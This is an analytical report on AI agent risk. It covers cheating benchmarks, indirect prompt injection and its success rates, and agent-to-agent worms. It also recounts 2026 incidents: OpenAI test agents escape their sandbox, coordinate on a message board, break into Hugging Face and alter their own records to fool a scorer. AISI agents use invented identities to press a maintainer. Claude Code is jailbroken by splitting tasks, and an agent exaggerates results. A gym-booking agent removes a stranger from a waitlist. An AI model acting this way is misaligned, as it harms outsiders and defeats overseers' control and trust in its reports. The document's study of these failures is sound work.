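| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 |

Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment at the AI company in only three of 20 runs, but it almost always helped the founder. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse. Claude Opus 4.7 intervened in the experiment only twice and altered records only three times, so developers do not have to choose between a model that obeys criminals and one that rebels against honest managers.

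GPT-5.5 behaved inconsistently across runs of the same scenario. It altered the records in some runs, refused in others, and in others warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A company that tried it once and saw it refuse would have learned little about what it would do next time.

### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking can occur without a criminal user or a moral dilemma, and tools give models more ways to do it. For example, a model with access to the files can change the program that marks its answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping a required check or tampering with the functions that assess the work.

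The safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Its cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

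Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent had permission to delete files, so access rules would have prevented the loss only if someone had thought to protect that particular file.

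Other tests give quite different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, cheating 11% of the time, compared with 39% for the next-best model and 78% for Grok. On the other test, Opus 5.5's rate was just over a third as high, but it ranked behind four OpenAI models. Both tests put Grok near the bottom, so they are more useful for telling very bad models from good ones than for ranking the best. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that telling an agent to do its own work can sometimes help.

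The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests by taking actions that were forbidden or outside the task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned, the models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Agents later cheated in the same way outside the simulations, when they attacked real systems during tests in 2026.

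TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so the rate should be very close to zero. With 100 independent opportunities a day, an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and one that cheated 4.1% of the time would be almost certain to. But Gray Swan built a tempting shortcut into every scenario, and most ordinary jobs may not contain one. The number of incidents in the field depends on

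incidents = tasks × share of tasks with such an opportunity × rate of cheating when there is one

The tracker measures only the last of the three terms, how often agents cheat when a shortcut is available. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a day and one task in 1,000 offers a shortcut. At a cheating rate of 4.1%, they would cheat about 41 times a day. If one task in ten offered a shortcut, they would cheat about 4,100 times a day. The same formula applies to blackmail, but the share of tasks that offer an opportunity for it is probably tiny.

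Most of those 41 incidents would be trivial. They are relevant to catastrophe partly because one might be serious, and partly because the habit may spread to other behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that holds generally, a developer who lets a model fake its test results is also teaching it more serious misbehaviour.

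### Why an agent obeys a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a cake recipe from the web, and the recipe's author has added a line telling AI assistants to end their summaries with a joke about penguins. If the agent adds the joke, it has followed a stranger's instruction. The joke is harmless, but the agent would have followed a harmful instruction by the same process. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the injected text does not come from the user.

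Ordinary software can defend against a similar problem by keeping commands separate from data. For example, a program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database stores the name and never runs it, even if the customer typed a command into the name field. A language model, however, receives the developer's rules, the user's request and text from tools as one sequence, and processes all of it with the same calculation. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give less authority to text from tools. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in that text, but nothing in the model's design prevents it from doing so.

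Users often want agents to follow instructions in the text they read, as in "Deal with the jobs in my manager's email", so developers can't solve the problem of hijacking by training agents to ignore all such instructions. The agent has to judge which instructions have the user's authority, and it can make mistakes that a database avoids by keeping commands separate from names.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in early 2023, shortly before OpenAI launched plugins. Later that year Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined those plugins. They listed ways that users, plugins and the chatbot platform could attack one another, and found existing plugins that showed the potential for such attacks. They also warned that anyone could write a plugin, and that plugins communicated with the model in ordinary language, which is open to interpretation. A tool's description also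 goes into the prompt, so a dishonest developer could use it to influence a model before the model calls the tool.

### How often the attacks work

Gray Swan ran a competition, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, across 44 scenarios and 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and no model withstood every attack. The successful attempts led to simulated violations such as illegal payments and disclosure of private data.

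*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material, and 5.7% for direct requests. For attacks meant to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These averages must count attempts differently from the overall totals, since 62,000 out of 1.8 million is only about 3.4%, so the gap between the two kinds of attack is more informative than either rate. One likely reason for the gap is that developers had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users and much less time on bad requests inside documents. When the researchers reused a selection of the attacks, most models broke nearly every rule within ten attempts.

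In a second, harder competition, attackers had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing message gets the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user unknowingly misses the deadline.

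The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, which suggests that greater capability alone won't solve the problem.

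Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find that out or guess, so the rates are not estimates of how often attacks on real users succeed. But the competition lasted only three weeks and offered $40,000 in total prizes, and a thief who expected to steal more than that could afford to keep trying for longer.

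The newest figures come from the tracker, which measures how often an attacker succeeds against an agent within 15 attempts. iAfrica reports rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download. Google had the least resistant model in the competition and now has the most resistant one in the tracker. The tests differ too much to say how large the improvement is, but it shows that developers can make agents more resistant without the firm boundary that databases have.

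An agent's resistance to hijacking by outsiders is also separate from its honesty. Google makes both the model that resisted injection best and the model that cheated most, so a buyer who checked only one of the two scores could easily choose a dangerous agent.

Even an attack with a low success rate leaves many victims if it is easy to repeat. Someone who emailed a million agents and fooled one in 1,000 would control 1,000 mailboxes. In practice the success rate would probably vary widely between messages, because agents built on the same model tend to react to a message in the same way. A particular message might fool almost none of them or a very large share. In the competition, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies.

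### Entrances and exits

For hostile text to cause harm through an agent, it must reach the agent, and the agent must have a tool that can do harm. A tool that reads web pages lets hostile text in, a tool that makes payments can do harm, and a mailbox does both, since strangers can write to it and the agent can send from it. The number of routes from hostile text to a harmful action is the number of tools through which outsiders can reach the agent multiplied by the number of tools that can do harm. An agent with five of each has 25 routes. Adding a mailbox gives it six of each and 36 routes, an increase of 11.

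This is the most precise form of the 2023 worry about combinations of plugins. If either number is zero, there are no routes. An agent that reads strangers' email but can't send, pay or delete anything can still mislead its user, but the user has to act before any other harm is done. A payment agent that reads only a company's own verified invoices is much harder for an attacker to reach. Developers can therefore divide work between a reading agent and an acting agent and restrict what passes between them. This is less convenient, since an agent that can both read a bill and pay it is more useful than one that can do only half the job. Customers seem to be choosing convenience, since Stein found that tools able to change something outside the model make up a growing share of usage.

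If a hijacked agent writes messages that other agents read, it may pass the hostile instruction on to them, like a computer worm. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with AI email assistants in a test setting.

Like an epidemic, such an attack grows only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. Suppose each hijacked agent writes to 50 others. If one in 200 obeys, each hijacks an average of 0.25 others, and the attack dies out. If one in ten obeys, each hijacks five, and the fourth round alone would add 625 for every agent hijacked at the start. The tested rates cover both cases, ranging from well under 1% for a single attempt on the best models to 94.3% within 15 attempts on the worst.

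The result would therefore depend heavily on which models people use and how freely their agents write to each other. Limiting how many messages an agent may send without approval would slow the spread. Using a mixture of models would also slow it, if the same text didn't work on all of them. A worm that only sent harmless messages would be a nuisance, but one that reached agents with access to payments could cause losses on the scale of the lowest threshold. To prevent that, people would have to notice the worm and revoke the agents' access to payments faster than the agents could pass it on.

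## Agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

In July 2026, several hundred agents at OpenAI took part in breaking into another company. Agents there passed around instructions that no person had written, whereas a person wrote the message that AI assistants passed on in the email worm that Cohen and colleagues demonstrated. Within weeks of the break-in, other organisations reported that agents they were testing had also attacked real systems.

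### Notes between agents

The trouble at OpenAI began with tasks that no agent could have completed. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried unsuccessfully to break into the internal service from which agents install software. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a protein database file used the same service to leave a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although the agents were supposed to be working alone.

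OpenAI had several chances to see what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and decided the test could continue. By 4 July agents were using the software service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and tests resumed on 7 July. The managers leading the response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

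### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The main model was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

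By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that were already public and posted them for the others. From 11 to 13 July, agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown security flaws and ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took complete control of at least one machine, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

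OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, to investigate how the agents had behaved. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents later joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had seen any of OpenAI's data.

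OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because agents had broken into OpenAI too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they had gained administrator access to part of its research computing and could read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, nine days after the agents first ran commands on its servers.

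OpenAI stopped the test. By 23 July it had shut down all its work with that family of models, except for one little-used copy that it found on 29 July. The company reports no effect on its customers' data. The recorded harm was stolen code and data, compromised credentials and a great deal of repair work at both companies.

### A deception that gained nothing

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

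The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Part of the reason must be that an agent that finishes its task doesn't need to ask for help. But OpenAI also found that some agents took bigger risks the more they reasoned about a task.

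Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Over a training run that fed into the research model, agents tried more often to probe hidden files and system settings, and sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI thinks rewarding such behaviour may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the cybersecurity test.

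OpenAI (2026) first reported in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood Research found a different motive. Within hours of finding one another on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. However, they had found information online that the test also checks how an agent obtained its flag, and they judged that the scoring program might reject theirs. According to Forlini, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some altered the records of their own actions to make them look legitimate.

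OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked that check. The agents already had what they needed for a full score, so the attack did not raise their score.

The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, and OpenAI found no motive beyond doing well on the test. Bengio and colleagues describe a very different scenario, in which an AI system hides its aims from people until it is strong enough to defeat them. But false records mislead a human investigator as effectively as they mislead a scoring program, whatever the agent's reason for making them.

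### How agents recruited one another

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". Some looked for security flaws and others coordinated, but they did not work together very well. One agent complained on the message board that others were blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and had ignored its requests to pause.

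One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, though here no attacker had planted the text.

Other agents refused to join. Some read about the attack on the message board, called it unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited objections, and another agent vetoed the idea. Most of these agents ran on the same model, so training alone did not determine whether an agent joined. What each agent happened to read and how it then reasoned probably mattered a great deal. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack, but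 the 700 that did were more than enough to carry it out.

Herd had hoped in 2023 that agents would write out their reasoning in English. These agents did, so a monitoring program could have read it. OpenAI had such programs but was not running them on this test. When OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records, the system flagged the behaviour early enough to have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

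OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which fits Noah Smith's argument that a dangerous AI system would reveal itself through some lesser crime first. Smith also expected people to be on guard afterwards, but OpenAI had let its test continue after an alert two weeks before the break-in.

### More than a hundred notices

After the break-in, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records for other cases. On its findings page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company still describes Hugging Face as the most severe case it has identified. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected to notify more. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal named the US Departments of Commerce and Education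 and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

Not all of these organisations were hacked. OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent read was meant to be public. Some notices are about agents posting material on other people's websites, which OpenAI calls agent spam. The total also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI found these cases by searching the records of an enormous amount of activity.

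The later cases matter mainly because some of them did not involve hacking tests. In June an agent assigned to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions got around restrictions on a government website to do so. OpenAI discovered this during a review in mid-August and told the agencies concerned between 10 and 24 September. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) lists four Australian agencies whose sites OpenAI's models had accessed without authorisation, while TechSpot reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare statistics portal. The agents saw no individual patient's records. In another case, a model trying to cheat on a mathematical proof publicly posted a researcher's access key.

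Outside researchers counted about 17,000 posts by agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents had used the wiki to exchange information, including ways to escape their sandboxes. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name beginning with ZZZ. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

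The review costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day in computing. At $500,000 a day, it would take about five and a half years to cost a billion dollars, which suggests that these incidents fall far short of even the lowest threshold for catastrophe.

### Fake identities at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own case four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It was testing whether seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

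AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people, organisations or services outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

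Mythos 5 went outside the test's bounds in about one run in five. But the runs were not independent, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the out-of-bounds actions, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The rate for an agent starting fresh could be much lower.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and other people's software might then have used that code. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code.

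On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only somebody's vigilance prevented harm.

The agents' instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents had everything they needed for the intended solution and still exceeded its limits. AISI does not know how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was simulated would be less deceitful than it looks,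 but just as dangerous to that person.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another company's agent had left in public. Reusing a key falls far short of joint planning, but it means that one company's agent can benefit from another's misbehaviour without either company arranging it. Testing each company's model separately would miss this.

AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner, as models became more capable. Four days before the incident, OpenAI had announced that agents taking a hacking test had attacked a real company, yet AISI went ahead with its own hacking test on the open internet. Although AISI staff may have planned the test weeks earlier, the public warning did not prevent a second incident at an organisation whose job is to study such risks.

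### A real website with a fictional name

Some of the 2026 cases involved much less initiative. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for developers, had set OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated environment. It told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so the model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. It got in through a basic security weakness and used login details it found there. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused its tests and has found no effect beyond that site's own data.

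The model followed its instructions, and the people running the test made the mistake, so the case is a better example of an ordinary accident with a capable agent than of misalignment. The target could just as easily have shared its name with a clinic's website.

Irregular reported related incidents to other AI companies that had used the same testing environment. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions that one of Anthropic's cases also involved a misconfigured machine. These cases make it unlikely that the problem is specific to OpenAI's training, though a hack during a misconfigured test is weaker evidence of a model's aims than an agent inventing people to vouch for its code.

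### Deceptive agents or badly run tests?

Some observers think these cases match what theorists had predicted. Astral Codex Ten calls the Hugging Face attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI system pursuing success at a task in ways its makers did not intend. The security expert Bruce Schneier has long compared such systems to genies, which grant a wish as worded but in a way the wisher regrets. On this view, an agent can do harm without being given a bad goal. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a good test score, and they used theft, false records and a coordinated attack on an outside company to get it. AISI wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

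Others see these incidents as hacking tests that got out of hand. The developers had told the agents to hack and removed the filters that would have stopped them. Some tests contained impossible tasks or faulty instructions, and the damage was small. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave its agents, which makes it harder to judge how far they went beyond it. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but OpenAI did not invent the break-in for publicity, because Hugging Face had detected and reported it independently.

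The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence for the second view, but it could still leave many bad runs. As an illustration, if the same reduction applied to Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test, one bad run in five would become one in 500, and a million equally difficult and tempting jobs would still produce 2,000 bad runs. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objects that this kind of safeguard treats the symptoms of misalignment without removing it. That may not matter to a company's customers while the safeguard works, but it matters a great deal if a criminal runs a model with the safeguards removed. OpenAI expects models that anyone can download to reach similar abilities soon.

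The Australian case is also evidence that the problem isn't limited to hacking tests, because looking up public spending on skin medicines is ordinary office work. It also did less harm, as might be expected from such a task. The most reasonable conclusion is that hard tasks, missing safeguards and open access made bad behaviour much more likely and much more serious, but the tendency to get around obstacles existed without them.

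### Which premises gain support

The first premise of the catastrophe argument is that tools let a model's output take effect without a person carrying it out. These cases support that premise more firmly than a laboratory experiment could. Agents broke into servers, copied private code and wrote to strangers. In the largest case, the company running the agents did not know what they were doing for over a week.

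They also support the premise about combinations, and weaken the reply that developers can still withhold access. OpenAI had withheld internet access, but the agents obtained it through a service meant only for installing software, and then used several ordinary public websites in the attack. Withholding access therefore protects people only as far as the underlying software is secure.

These incidents partly support instrumental convergence. Agents collected passwords, administrator rights and computing power that their tasks did not require, because these might be useful later. In Thorstad's terms, this is evidence for Goal Pursuit, at least in models trained to be persistent, but not for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents sought control of servers for a test score and showed no sign of seeking lasting power over people.

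The cases provide almost no evidence about competition. AISI points out that such tests had commonly disabled filters and allowed internet access, but the purpose was to measure what models could do. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, even though this hurt its own research.

The premise about dependence remains untested. OpenAI could lock away its research model within days because only a few of its own staff used it.

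## Harm recorded from agents in ordinary use

The most serious harm recorded from agents in ordinary use comes from people who asked them to break into other organisations' computers, and the agents did much of what they were asked. This differs from the OpenAI and AISI cases, where both organisations wanted their agents to stay inside the tests.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

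In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code for espionage, and it believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

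The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Reviewers have the same difficulty with combinations of tools, because the harm is visible only in the whole sequence. The group mostly used free security tools that anyone can download, and connected them to Claude through MCP.

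People still chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. Someone who needs ten minutes for every four hours of an agent's work could supervise 24 such attacks at once.

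Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which slowed them down, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False reports like these are usually a problem for honest users.

All these figures come from a company describing the misuse of its own product. Its report doesn't name any victims or estimate the damage, so outsiders can't check how much the stolen data was worth.

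Anthropic banned the accounts involved, as it has banned many others. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises the company's analysis of 832 accounts that it closed for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them were used to write malware. The total includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and an attacker who loses an account can switch to another company's model.

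### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026, a programmer released ARTEX, a free program that uses a group of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one, which makes switching models very easy. The programmer says it was meant only for authorised security testing, but attackers were using it by August. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no sign of refusing when the user called the attack a test. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The programmer removed the original in October, but copies still circulate.

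iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives both attempts and successes for two of the campaigns, so their success rates can be compared with the 2025 espionage case.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Confirmed breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code, 2025 | about 30 | "a handful" | unclear |
| Customers of a ConnectWise backup service, 2026 | more than 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% |
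| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, 2026 | more than 200 | at least 9 | about 4% |

In the ConnectWise case, attackers took over the logins that a backup service used to reach its customers' Microsoft 365 systems, and tried them on one customer after another. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the attackers tried to enter 2,250 customers' systems. The number of confirmed breaches is about one-fourteenth of that, though Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the logins gave access to more than 2,250 customers.

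South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using a free program called ARTEX. A few people can evidently use it to do what used to require a larger group.

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an operation, recorded by Amazon on decoy computers, in which agents stole access keys for commercial AI models and used them to get the computing they needed to find more keys. People designed the operation to work this way, whereas theorists had predicted that agents would acquire resources on their own in order to continue. Even so, an operation that steals computing faster than it uses it can grow larger than its owner's budget would allow.

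Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Some had disabled services and others had broken into systems. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the Centre found that attackers were using known tools against known weaknesses, but could now work faster and more persistently at low cost. They searched for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The Centre added that established security measures were not obsolete and that basic good practice had become even more important.

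The British assessment fits Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that defenders can keep up if they take the right measures. But the advice to replace weak passwords is decades old, and the attacks worked because many organisations had not followed it. An old weakness used to be fairly safe if nobody looked for it, but the Centre warns that agents can find weaknesses in minutes that might have gone unnoticed for years.

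On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the warning followed break-ins at several US government systems, including an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information and the National Crime Information Center, the database through which police forces share warrants. Officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX, but the agencies have not confirmed this and China rejects the accusation. The extent of the intrusions is still unclear.

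### Japan's data breaches

Japan requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them, so its figures show the autumn rise month by month. Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives 212 reports in July, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

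*Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. The timing is consistent with this, since tools like ARTEX had just become available, but the reports cover unauthorised access of every kind. The article also explains that one attack on a cloud provider can lead several affected companies to file reports, so reports can increase faster than attacks.

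TRT Haber's *Financial Times*, a Turkish summary of the newspaper's reporting, cites a much lower private count. A research institute found 193 cyber incidents in Japan in all of October, less than a quarter of the regulator's figure for half the month. The institute's count had also more than doubled since September, so both sources support a steep rise, but neither shows how much of it AI caused.

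The counts of people affected by leaks reported since April add up to 260 million, more than twice the population of Japan. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* points out that someone whose data leaked three times may be counted three times. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, which lowers the total.

The number of leaked records is also a poor guide to money lost. Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* describes a breach of a survey website that exposed the details of 948,498 members. Thieves exchanged reward points worth 2.86 million yen, about three yen per member, for gift codes. In an attack on a brokerage's contractor, which the firm believed to be AI-assisted, intruders placed unauthorised orders in seven customers' accounts. The brokerage has restored all seven, according to The Straits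 Times' *Data breach threatens to expose 125,000 staff records across Japan’s police forces*. The thieves could still use the stolen details for fraud later, and that fraud might not be traced to the original breach.

### The gym booking and other accidents

The harm in those cases was deliberate. In August 2026 ABC News reported on an Australian man, Andrew, whose agent harmed a stranger while running an errand. Andrew had asked OpenClaw, a free agent program that he ran with Claude as its model, to book a popular morning class at his gym. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce the limits shown on the gym's website, and booked him into classes months further ahead than the rules allowed.

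Andrew was also on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. The agent said it had been testing whether the software checked who was cancelling a reservation, and the software did not. When Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, it replied that it couldn't. At his request, it drafted an email to the software's supplier about the flaw.

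ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, issued a notice about the case the day after the news report. ASD says Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and treats it as an example of an agent using a loophole that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with the user's intention. This behaviour is known as reward hacking, and here it occurred outside a test. ASD advises people to approve and monitor their agents' actions, especially those that could affect other users.

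Limiting the agent's permissions would have helped only if Andrew had kept it off the booking site. He never gave it authority over other members' reservations. The gym's software mistakenly gave everyone that authority, and the agent found this error. A user who carefully limits an agent's access to his own accounts may therefore not know what it can do through other people's badly written software.

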